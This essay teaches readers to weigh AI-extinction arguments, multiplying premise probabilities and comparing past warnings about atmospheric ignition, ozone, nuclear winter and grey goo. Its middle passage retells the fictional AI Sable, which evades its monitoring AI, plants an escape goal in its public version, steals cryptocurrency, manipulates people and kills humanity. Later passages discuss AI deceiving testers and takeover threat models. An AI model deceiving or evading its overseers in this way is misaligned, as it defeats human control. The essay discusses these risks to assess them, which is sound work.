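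Experts also break the rule that two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. In his post *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky himself describes a test of 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although a suspension after an invasion is only one of the ways a suspension could happen.

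The details in a doomsday book can make a disaster easier to picture while making the predicted story less probable. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI system will escape its developers and do serious damage within ten years. The book then describes a system that pays for its computers with stolen cryptocurrency, which she thinks would happen in half of such cases. It recruits lonely people who believe it loves them in 30 per cent of those, and releases a disease in 10 per cent of what remains. The full story has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.3 per cent, which makes it about 67 times less probable than the claim she started with. A critic who thinks a silly detail refutes the theory makes the opposite mistake. An objection to the part about lonely people makes the full story less probable, but it hardly changes the probability that an AI system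 will escape and do serious damage.

The analysts at the congress have a partial defence. Each of them saw only one of the two statements, and the mention of Poland may have reminded one group of a route to a diplomatic break that the other group had overlooked. In that case the higher estimate was reasonable, and the mistake was the other group's failure to imagine that route. The defence does not cover a bet described in the same post, in which people chose between two sequences of results and could win $25 if theirs came up. The longer sequence was the shorter one with an extra result in front, so it could win only if the shorter one did too, and anyone who chose it reduced their chance of winning.

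### What scenarios are good for

The defence of the analysts is also the best defence of scenarios. A scenario can show a reader a route to extinction that she had not imagined. Suppose she thinks the probability of extinction is close to zero, then reads a story that ends in extinction and decides, on reflection, that the story has a 1 per cent chance of happening. She now has to give extinction a probability of at least 1 per cent, even though the story contained no new facts about the world.

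Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman (2025) wrote the scenarios in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* to answer the question "But how?", which many people ask when scientists warn of extinction. They sort the possible answers by who, if anyone, intends to kill. The deaths may be an unintended result of industrial progress, or they may be intended by states, institutions, individuals or an AI system. For most of these classes they tell a story, which they present as preventable. They also want a published example to make such futures easier to discuss, because people who privately find them plausible may still feel odd raising them.

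The probabilities of mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe add together, while each uncertain detail added to a single route lowers its probability. Critch and Tsimerman make their five classes exclusive by putting each case into the first class that fits, so a reader who gave each class a probability of 2 per cent would have to give 10 per cent to the whole. The classes are also exhaustive, but only because every killing is either intended or not. That doesn't make any of them likely, since someone could classify the ways bicycles might wipe out humanity just as completely.

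Scenarios also make it easier to see and criticize assumptions that can go unnoticed in an abstract argument. In the story about states, armies hand their drones to automated systems with fixed "red lines". One violation triggers a response that crosses another line, and leaders who want to stop the fighting look weak to their own citizens. The story works only if armies give up any quick and dependable way of calling the drones off, and a reader can ask a soldier whether they would. In the story without intent, robots gain legal rights from about 2029, become the main producers and consumers, and cover farmland with solar panels until most people starve. A reader who doubts that parliaments would grant those rights can ask whether the starvation would happen without them.

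An author misuses a scenario by later treating it as if it had established something. Writers usually guard against this with a disclaimer, and Barkett suggests testing whether the disclaimer narrows the claims that follow or introduces real alternatives. In his view, Amodei fails this test because he objects to AI leaders who talk like prophets and then forecasts a doubling of the human lifespan. Barkett's close reading of two essays does not show how readers reacted to them, but his test can be applied to any text.

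### Striking out the storytelling

A reader can separate a book's conventions from its argument by first crossing out every invented story, every analogy, and every mention of who the author is or who agrees with him. She then lists the remaining claims and writes beside each one what the author offers in support: a document, an experiment, a calculation or nothing. Finally, she restores anything she crossed out that is evidence, such as an insider's account of something he saw. She can also restore an analogy if the author has shown that the two cases are alike in the respect that matters.

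A reader should also look up some of the sources, because a footnote can be there to follow convention rather than to support a claim. The Breakthrough Institute's *After Revelatory Environmentalism* checked a claim in *The Uninhabitable Earth*, in which David Wallace-Wells blames a warming climate for kidney disease among sugarcane workers in El Salvador. The institute reports that sugarcane workers suffer from the disease far more than people in similar jobs, and that the likely cause is ash from burnt cane, with heat perhaps making it worse. The institute campaigns against apocalyptic environmentalism, and one bad example does not discredit a book. Still, a reader can check this example in an afternoon without expertise in climate science.

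In the first part of the 2025 book, a reader can cross out the competing gods and the tales about Mink, a chatbot that its makers train to keep users chatting. In the simplest tale, Mink becomes superintelligent and cages people so that they will chat forever. In later ones, it prefers artificial partners or meaningless strings of text. The reader can also set aside the comparison between training an AI and human evolution until they have examined whether it holds. The book's account of how engineers train AI systems remains, because it has independent support. The claim that training would almost certainly produce aims fatal to people loses most of what made it vivid, and it is the claim that most needs other support.

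The second part is almost entirely the story of Sable, a fictional AI. A new technique makes Sable smarter the more chips it runs on, and its makers set it to work on hard mathematical problems with all the chips they have. They forbid it to improve itself, and a smaller AI monitors it. Sable drifts into a way of thinking the smaller AI cannot follow, and plants its wish to escape in the version the company sells to the public. Copies of that version steal cryptocurrency, rent computers and recruit human helpers, some of whom consider Sable their boyfriend. Sable still needs people to keep its data centres running, so it does not kill them yet. It spreads a mild infection that later causes cancer, and people desperate for cures give it more and more computing power to find them. Once it no longer needs anyone, it kills everyone, either on purpose or as a side effect of its industry.

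Because Yudkowsky and Soares present Sable as only an example, their general argument can survive mistakes about the infection or the boyfriends. The sudden jump in ability matters more to their argument. In the story, a new technique makes a safe system dangerous before anybody notices, and Yudkowsky and Soares demand a halt now, rather than closer monitoring, partly because they believe no adequate warning will come. They could argue that companies would waste a warning even if they had one, but that is a separate claim that needs evidence about companies. The escapes of AI agents in summer 2026 make one part of the story easier to believe, but they are not evidence of a sudden jump in ability.

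In the third part, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty, inspections of large collections of chips, a ban on research that makes AI cheaper to train, and military strikes on data centres in countries that refuse. A reader can set aside their comparison with nuclear arms control until they have shown that chips are as easy to police as warheads. The rest of this part is about what to do if the first part is right, so it cannot make the first part more credible.

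Garrison Lovely's *Obsolete* (2026) is about the same danger, but it is a journalist's book, based on reporting and research. It shares some of the same conventions. The title is a one-word verdict, the subtitle ends "and How to Stop It", and the book's website displays a long column of praise, which readers can disregard. But Lovely organises the book around questions a sceptic would ask, such as whether people could just unplug the machines, whether AI is a bubble, and what China would do. He also says that he changed his mind a lot while writing, and became both more afraid of the present course and more hopeful about changing it.

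A reported book should lose less when a reader crosses out the storytelling, because documents and interviews can stand without it. But they best support an account of what companies are doing and why. A reader could accept every reported fact about the race to replace human workers and still have no good estimate of whether its winner would kill them. Good reporting can make that gap harder to notice than a fable does, because nobody mistakes a character in a fable, such as the god of the early humans, for a source.

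## Writing the argument out as premises with probabilities

Once a reader has crossed out the storytelling, she has a list of claims but doesn't yet know which ones the conclusion depends on. She can find out by writing the book's case as a numbered argument whose conclusion must be true if all its premises are. She can then give each premise a probability and work out how much confidence in the conclusion the argument justifies.

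### Rebuilding the argument of the 2025 book

The reader first writes down the conclusion, in words no stronger than the author's. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The reader then writes their reasons next to the conclusion. In brief, they argue that training produces goals developers did not choose and that a superintelligence would outthink anyone who opposed it.

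She then asks whether all these reasons could be true and the conclusion still false. They could. Developers might notice the wrong goals and correct them in time. The machine might be cleverer than everyone and still lose, because it lacks factories or allies. Or it might win and leave people alive. Each of these possibilities points to a missing premise, and a fuller version of the argument has to rule them all out:

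1. A superintelligence that developers train by today's methods would have goals that conflict with human survival.
2. Its developers would not correct those goals before it could act on them.
3. It would try to take control, and neither people nor other AI systems could stop it.
4. Once in control it would kill everyone, on purpose or as a side effect.

The unconditional forecast adds a fifth premise, that somebody will build the machine.

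The reader should also mark the premises that informed people dispute. Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open, each tied to a premise on the list. One is how hard it is to align an AI system, which means giving it the goals its developers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computers, where a small fault can be fatal and hard to repair. Kraus answers that analogies can mislead when a technology has no clear precedent. Evolution, for example, had no engineer who could pause it, run tests and make changes. He also thinks AI systems might help people solve alignment, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system able to do so would already be too dangerous to trust.

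Kraus also asks whether a hostile system would win. Cheap AI monitors could read its messages, and billions of other capable AI systems might oppose it. The authors expect those other systems to side with each other against people, since nobody would know how to control them either. Finally, Kraus asks what will happen before such a conflict. In the story of Sable, a company does no real safety testing on a machine that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics. Nobody then suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. Kraus finds it hard to believe that a society would act this way after years of visible trouble from weaker systems.

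The premise about correcting the goals in time rests on a further assumption. In Asterisk, Collier writes that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a fast takeoff, a sharp jump from below human ability to far above it, but spend only two sentences of their introduction on it and never defend it. They say humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". Collier argues that if abilities grow gradually, developers get more than one shot, because they can learn from each system before building the next. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff.

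He may be right about that, but Collier is right that something is missing. The argument needs the claim that methods which keep weaker systems safe will fail on the first system able to kill everyone. A sudden jump would make such a failure likely, but it could also happen with gradual progress, because a system might behave well only while it has no chance of winning. Kraus found a reply along these lines in the book's online supplement, which says that an AI people can safely test operates "under a different regime" from one that could kill them. He could not find a clear reason to expect such a sharp difference. The reader should therefore write down the weaker claim, that the safety methods will fail, and mark it as disputed. Refuting the sudden jump would not be enough to refute this claim.

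Authors can also include a premise that their conclusion doesn't depend on. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize that engineers train AI systems rather than write them line by line. Collier recalls that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he still expected programmers to write AI systems. His reason then was that an AI's values would change drastically as it improved itself. If an author would keep his conclusion without a premise, evidence for that premise should add little to a reader's confidence in the conclusion.

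### The step from disaster to extinction

The final premise, that the machine would kill everyone, is easy to overlook because a reader who has just imagined losing a war to a superintelligence may feel that nothing remains to prove. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats it as a separate problem and distinguishes human extinction from both an irreversible collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Billions of people could die and the survivors could still rebuild. People could also remain numerous and prosperous but have no say in what happens to them.

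Anyone who argues that humanity will go extinct has to explain why nobody would survive anywhere. People live far apart, depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, and adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a chain in which a dangerous process starts and spreads, attempts to stop it fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and recovery fails. They insist that evidence for one link is not evidence for the rest. For instance, a report that AI agents have damaged a company's computers is not evidence about whether a village with its own wells and fields would survive a war with machines.

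They also show how to calculate the probability of a catastrophe that ends in one of the three permanent outcomes, by multiplying the probability of the catastrophe by the probability that it leads to at least one of them. They give no figures, but a reader can supply her own. If she gives a catastrophe for civilisation a probability of 20 per cent, and thinks humanity would avoid every permanent outcome in 90 per cent of such cases, the result is 2 per cent. She then has to add the probability of permanent outcomes that need no catastrophe, such as institutions gradually handing their decisions to machines until nobody can take them back.

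Defenders of the 2025 book have a partial answer. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that nuclear contamination doesn't try to spread or resist a clean-up, whereas a hostile AI would try to do both. Because such an AI could also search for the village, extinction is more likely to follow defeat than to follow an earthquake or a plague, but only if the AI wants everyone dead or destroys what they live on. Collier reports that AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over, but disagree more about whether people would die out as a result.

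### Multiplying dependent premises

When a conclusion needs several premises, the probability that they are all true is the product of their probabilities, provided each one assumes that the earlier ones hold. For three premises the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where the vertical bar means "given".

The condition matters because premises are often connected. Kraus's billions of other AI systems are a good defence only if their developers can control them. Suppose a reader thinks a hostile superintelligence would win in 40 per cent of all the futures she can imagine, but in 70 per cent of those in which nobody has learned to control any AI. The argument has already assumed that control has failed, so she should use 70 per cent. Using 40 per cent would make the conclusion look little more than half as likely as she believes it is.

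Carlsmith's paper is a full example of the method. He estimates the probability that a certain kind of AI system will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems make plans, understand how power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. The last column of the table shows how his estimate changes if a reader raises the probability of one premise by ten percentage points and leaves the others alone.

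| Premise, assuming those above it | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | Total if this premise rises by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 5.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 5.8% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 6.4% |
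| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 5.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

Carlsmith puts only 40 per cent on the premise about difficulty because he expects ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems, unless they deceive the testers. He also puts 40 per cent on the premise that a trillion dollars of damage would grow into the defeat of humanity, because governments would have strong reasons to react to damage on that scale, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He calls all the figures unstable and says they should be "held very lightly".

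By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, for reasons he explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023). He had thought it 65 per cent likely that these systems would arrive, so his earlier total of 5 per cent implied a risk of only about 8 per cent once they existed. When he imagined facing a machine better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than an 8 per cent risk would warrant. If he kept the 65 per cent, a total of more than 10 per cent implies a risk of more than 15 per cent once the systems exist.

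The essay also contains a useful check on anyone's estimate. A person should never think it more than 50 per cent likely that her estimate will later double. Suppose a reader is at 5 per cent but thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she will be at 10 per cent in a few years. Those futures alone contribute 6 per cent, so her estimate should already be at least that high. Carlsmith allows that he may have received worrying evidence since 2021, or may just have been wrong then. He also admits that fear is not always a good guide. A passenger who knows that her phobia of flying will make her panic on board shouldn't therefore think a crash more likely.

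Changing one premise by ten points has little effect on the total, but changing several in the same direction can have a large one. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five figures by ten points brings his total to 12 per cent, and lowering each by ten points brings it to 1.8 per cent. Two readers can therefore disagree mildly about each of these premises and reach totals that differ by a factor of almost seven. Using his own low and high figures, Carlsmith got totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent.

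Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, gave each premise a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. His best estimate of the risk was 1.6 per cent, but he thinks averages mislead when the ranges are very wide, so he preferred to report that the risk is more likely than not below 3 per cent. Carlsmith tried something similar and warns that the method can miss connections between premises.

By the same arithmetic, the 2025 book's four premises have to average nearly 99 per cent for its conclusion to reach 95 per cent. If a reader gives each one 90 per cent, which is generous for premises that informed people dispute, the product is 66 per cent. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. That forecast adds a fifth premise, that somebody builds the machine, so the five have to average 99.9 per cent.

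### Too many steps and too few routes

Yudkowsky rejects this way of estimating in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best an even chance of passing each, which multiplies to 1.6 per cent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75 per cent, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*.

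Silver probably went wrong in his figures for the last two stages rather than in his low total. Those figures should have assumed a candidate who had already survived four stages, and such a candidate was stronger than Silver had supposed. The nomination surprised many people, and *Multiple stage fallacy* allows that it may have been reasonable to think it unlikely.

Even someone who does this can go wrong, because people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. If ten steps each have a true probability of 99 per cent, the whole chain has a probability of about 90 per cent. A cautious reader who gives each step 90 per cent gets a total of about 35 per cent. A critic who wants a low total can get one by splitting the argument into more steps. Yudkowsky says in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that he has never reasoned this way and advises others not to.

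Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends the method. He had wanted cryonics to work, and before building his model he chose the probability at which he would sign up. He argues that listing the steps makes people think each one through and protects them from the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to go more smoothly than they do. The two examples can't settle whether the method usually helps, because Yudkowsky chose them as cases he thought had gone wrong, and nobody yet knows whether cryonics works.

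The product rule is a theorem, so any error must come from the figures or the list of premises. A short argument can go wrong as easily as a long one because, as Carlsmith notes, its author may have packed several conditions into one premise. Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He admits that this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking about it in six premises. The check would be stronger if someone who had never seen the longer version supplied the figures.

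Treating every premise as necessary can also understate the risk. Carlsmith's total is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI because catastrophe could happen in ways his premises leave out. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Each extra route raises the total, as with Critch and Tsimerman's classes of scenario. Three independent routes with a probability of 10 per cent each give a total of about 27 per cent.

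According to *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, authors can inflate a probability by listing alternatives, just as they can shrink one by listing stages. If twenty independent routes each have a true probability of 1 per cent, the chance that at least one happens is about 18 per cent. If an author gives each route a modest-looking 5 per cent, that chance rises to about 64 per cent. The routes may also depend on the same thing. If all three routes in the earlier example need an invention that has a 10 per cent chance of ever existing, their combined probability cannot exceed 10 per cent, however many such routes the author adds.

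### When the argument itself is flawed

A reader can assign every figure carefully and still be using a bad argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, concluded that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, was riskier than the official estimates implied. They had no new physics. Their point was that a calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the calculation is right. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

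P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does. The formula gives her just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues consider one in a thousand an optimistic estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals.

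Critics of the colliders feared that a collision might create a black hole, or a form of "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions on the Moon, which has survived them. For an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, one influential analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year. If each step had only one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the limit the analysis put on the risk.

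The safety case did contain a flaw. The machine had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a selection effect. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival doesn't by itself show that such collisions are safe. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. The argument was faulty but its conclusion was acceptable, which is why the formula needs a separate figure for the chance of disaster when the argument fails. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who put the chance of a black-hole disaster at Geneva below 10⁻⁴⁰, and replies that the upper limit on the risk is mostly the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. That is correct for an upper limit, but the best estimate will usually be much lower.

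Using several independent arguments reduces the risk that a flaw in one will undermine the conclusion. Physicists gave three arguments that black holes made at Geneva would be safe. The black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would keep an electric charge and have detectable effects on ordinary stars and planets. If they lost the charge, such black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail. Ord and colleagues praised this work but wanted more. With 6.5 billion lives at stake and a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, even if the chance of a flaw were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and nobody had argued for so low a figure.

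They note that the formula works in the other direction for very high estimates, which is where a doomsday book needs it. Suppose an author's argument gives extinction a probability of 95 per cent. The reader trusts the argument at 30 per cent, and thinks that if it is unsound the probability of extinction by some other route is 3 per cent. Her estimate should be

0.95 × 0.30 + 0.03 × 0.70 = 0.306,

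or about 31 per cent. To reach 90 per cent she would have to trust the argument at nearly 95.

Ord and colleagues suggest calculating how far to trust an argument from three probabilities: that the background theory is adequate, that the author has applied it properly to the case, and that the calculation is free of slips. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because his theory was inadequate, since nobody yet knew about heat from radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. A reader of the 2025 book might give 50 per cent to its theory of how machines acquire goals and, if the theory is right, 60 per cent to its application to superintelligence. If she is 99 per cent sure that there are no slips,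 the product is about 30 per cent. But if she has already lowered her figures for the premises because of these same doubts, using this figure as well would count them twice.

The correction makes little difference to moderate estimates. If a reader is 80 per cent confident in Carlsmith's argument, which gives 5 per cent, and would otherwise say 3 per cent, the estimate becomes 4.6 per cent. The correction matters much more to a confident sceptic. If his argument puts the probability of extinction at 0.1 per cent, and he is 80 per cent confident in it but would otherwise say 5 per cent, his estimate should be about 1.1 per cent, eleven times his original figure.

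## Judging a mechanism that no one has seen cause a catastrophe

Most of the doubtful premises in the 2025 book concern its mechanism, which has never caused a catastrophe. That alone is no reason to give them a low probability. An engineer can know that a bridge will fall under 200 tonnes even if it has never carried that much. Laboratories have tested the steel, she can calculate the stresses, she has watched the bridge bend under 50 tonnes, and a colleague using a different method gets nearly the same answer.

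A reader can look for the same four kinds of support in a doomsday book. Researchers may have confirmed parts of the mechanism independently, ideally while studying something else. The author may be able to calculate the important quantities and put bounds on them, so that the conclusion holds even if some inputs are badly wrong. Someone may have tested the mechanism in conditions close to the dangerous ones, although the test is weaker evidence if something new could happen between the tested conditions and the dangerous ones. Rival models may also produce the same result, but this means little if they all share a doubtful assumption.

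Four older warnings show how much each kind of support is worth, because people have since learned a good deal about all of them.

### Setting fire to the air

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen. If the explosion made it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release energy, which would heat more air, and the reaction might spread around the world. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, recount that Robert Oppenheimer travelled to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, and that they decided they needed more experiments. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that a chain reaction was very unlikely. But before the first test in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

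A year later Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a secret report. Fusion adds energy to hot air, but electrons in the air also lose energy by giving off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. The report therefore defined a safety factor,

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production,

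and the air cannot keep burning while this factor is above 1.

Because they lacked measurements, the three physicists chose figures that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided with enough energy, and that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most that any likely reaction could supply. Even then, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, and it was that low only at about 100 billion degrees. A bomb heats the air to a few million degrees, at which nitrogen hardly fuses. To start a fire that could sustain itself, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to about 100 billion degrees. That would take the complete fission of roughly 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, whereas the first bomb had fissioned about one kilogram.

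The method also had independent support, since Teller and George Gamow had developed it in 1938 to work out how stars burn. The report's summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, added that electrons would lose still more energy to light, making a chain reaction impossible even with far larger bombs. The physicists admitted, however, that a more complicated kind of burning might exist, and they asked for experiments. In terms of Ord and colleagues' formula, they allowed for the chance that their own argument was flawed.

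In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion of nitrogen and similar nuclei. Fusion turned out to be less likely than the report had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons without igniting the atmosphere. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory, calculated in 1979 that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain.

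In Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024), Wiescher points out that the physicists still overlooked the neutrons from the bombs, which turned nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon that is now in every living thing. Their calculation had put a bound on only one danger. Wiescher also says that the early testers did not know how reliable their models were. The models proved good, but the testers had taken a risk they could not yet measure.

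### Ozone

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. Each atom then goes through a cycle:

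Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

Nobody had observed any loss of ozone, but there was separate evidence for several parts of the mechanism. James Lovelock had already found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, in amounts suggesting that most of the CFCs ever made were still in the atmosphere. Chemists had watched chlorine destroy ozone in the laboratory. Within a few years, balloon instruments also found chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the cycle, in the stratosphere.

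The size of the effect was much less certain. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual global loss at about 7 per cent in 1976, more than 16 per cent in 1979 and only 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. The estimates changed because laboratories kept correcting their measurements of how fast the reactions ran. By 1984, a sceptic could reasonably have thought the problem was going away.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this. Modellers had expected a small, slow loss, mostly about 40 kilometres up, but this loss was large and sudden, and most of it was below about 20 kilometres.

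The models had left out chemistry on solid surfaces. In the polar winter the stratosphere gets so cold that thin clouds form, and reactions on the cloud particles release chlorine from compounds that normally keep it harmless. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys ozone. Some scientists preferred other explanations, such as winds that lifted ozone-poor air from below, or nitrogen compounds produced by solar activity. These theories predicted different things, so researchers could test them against each other. In 1987 they flew instruments into the hole and found chlorine monoxide at more than a hundred times its normal level, in the same air that was losing ozone. The flights were still under way when governments signed the treaty that limited CFCs.

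Molina and Rowland were right about the cause, but the models built on their theory were badly wrong about where the damage would occur and how large it would be. Before 1985 nobody could have known whether the chemistry missing from those models would make the predicted damage larger or smaller. When a critic finds a serious error in a doomsday author's model, the danger may likewise be smaller or larger than the author thinks, and the author cannot assume that it is larger.

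### Smoke from burning cities

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues argued that a nuclear war could be followed by months of darkness and cold. Bombs would set cities on fire, and the soot would rise above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air. There it would block sunlight. They calculated that a 5,000-megaton war would lower temperatures in the middle of continents to between −15 and −25 °C. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no oceans or winds to bring warmth. By 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider had found considerably milder cooling with a three-dimensional model, a result people began to call nuclear autumn.

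The last part of the mechanism has good independent support, because large volcanic eruptions also cool the Earth by putting fine particles into the stratosphere. The doubtful part is whether the smoke would get that high.

An unplanned test of the theory of nuclear winter came in 1991, when Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned that the smoke might rise far enough to disrupt farming in Asia. It darkened and cooled the Gulf, but most of it stayed within a few kilometres of the ground, and it did not disrupt Asian farming. Sagan later admitted the mistake. The test counts against his understanding of how smoke rises, but oil wells burning separately in a desert are not much like a burning city. In 2017, some of the smoke from forest fires in British Columbia did reach the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed the soot and lifted it about another ten kilometres,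 much as the theory requires.

Climate modellers still disagree about how much a regional nuclear war would cool the world. In 2007 Alan Robock and his colleagues calculated that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs would cool it by more than 1 °C, assuming that five million tonnes of soot reached the upper atmosphere. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos under Jon Reisner simulated the fires themselves and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it, with little effect on climate. Robock's group replied that Reisner had assumed too little fuel. Modellers at Livermore then found that either result was possible, depending on how much fuel there was.

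These groups largely agree about what soot in the stratosphere would do but disagree about how much would get there. A reader who hears that the models conflict would do better to find the step where they conflict than to dismiss the whole theory or give each side half her confidence. Here, the disagreement depends partly on how much burnable material cities contain, which someone could measure.

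### Machines that copy themselves

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler predicted microscopic machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He warned that such copiers might escape and consume the living world, a danger that became known as grey goo. If one copier needs 1,000 seconds to make another, it has time for 36 doublings in ten hours, and there are then

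2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

of them. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, although Drexler noted that they would run out of chemicals long before.

This sum is correct, but it puts no useful bound on the danger because it leaves out the practical limits on the copiers, which would need energy and raw materials and would give off heat. In 2000, Robert Freitas estimated that copiers would need about 20 months to consume the living world if they worked slowly enough to keep the extra warming to about 4 °C and so avoid easy detection. Faster copiers would give off enough heat to be easily detected.

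Bacteria show that tiny things can copy themselves while living off their surroundings, so part of the mechanism had support. There was very little support for the rest. Nobody had built one of Drexler's machines or anything close to one, and the chemist Richard Smalley argued that they were impossible to build.

Drexler later withdrew an important premise. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not require any machine that could survive on its own. A factory could hold its tools in fixed positions and feed them specially prepared chemicals, and a tool that broke loose would not be able to work. They said someone would have to design a runaway self-copying machine on purpose, which would be difficult, and the machine would have little commercial use. They considered weapons a more serious concern.

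The grey goo warning became much less convincing without any new experiment, because it assumed engineers would have reason to build factory tools that can live in the wild, and nobody needs such a tool. Carlsmith's argument on AI includes a similar premise about incentives, which looks stronger because many customers want software that can pursue a goal without supervision.

### Goals nobody intended

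Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training produces goals nobody chose, and their best-known argument for this is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, but people did not come to want descendants above everything else, and they now use contraception. They also acquired a taste for sugar and fat, which once led them to good food, and now they eat ice cream. Nobody who knew only what evolution rewards could have predicted ice cream. In the passage of their book that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the preferences of a mature AI will be "practically impossible to predict" and almost certainly not aligned with our own.

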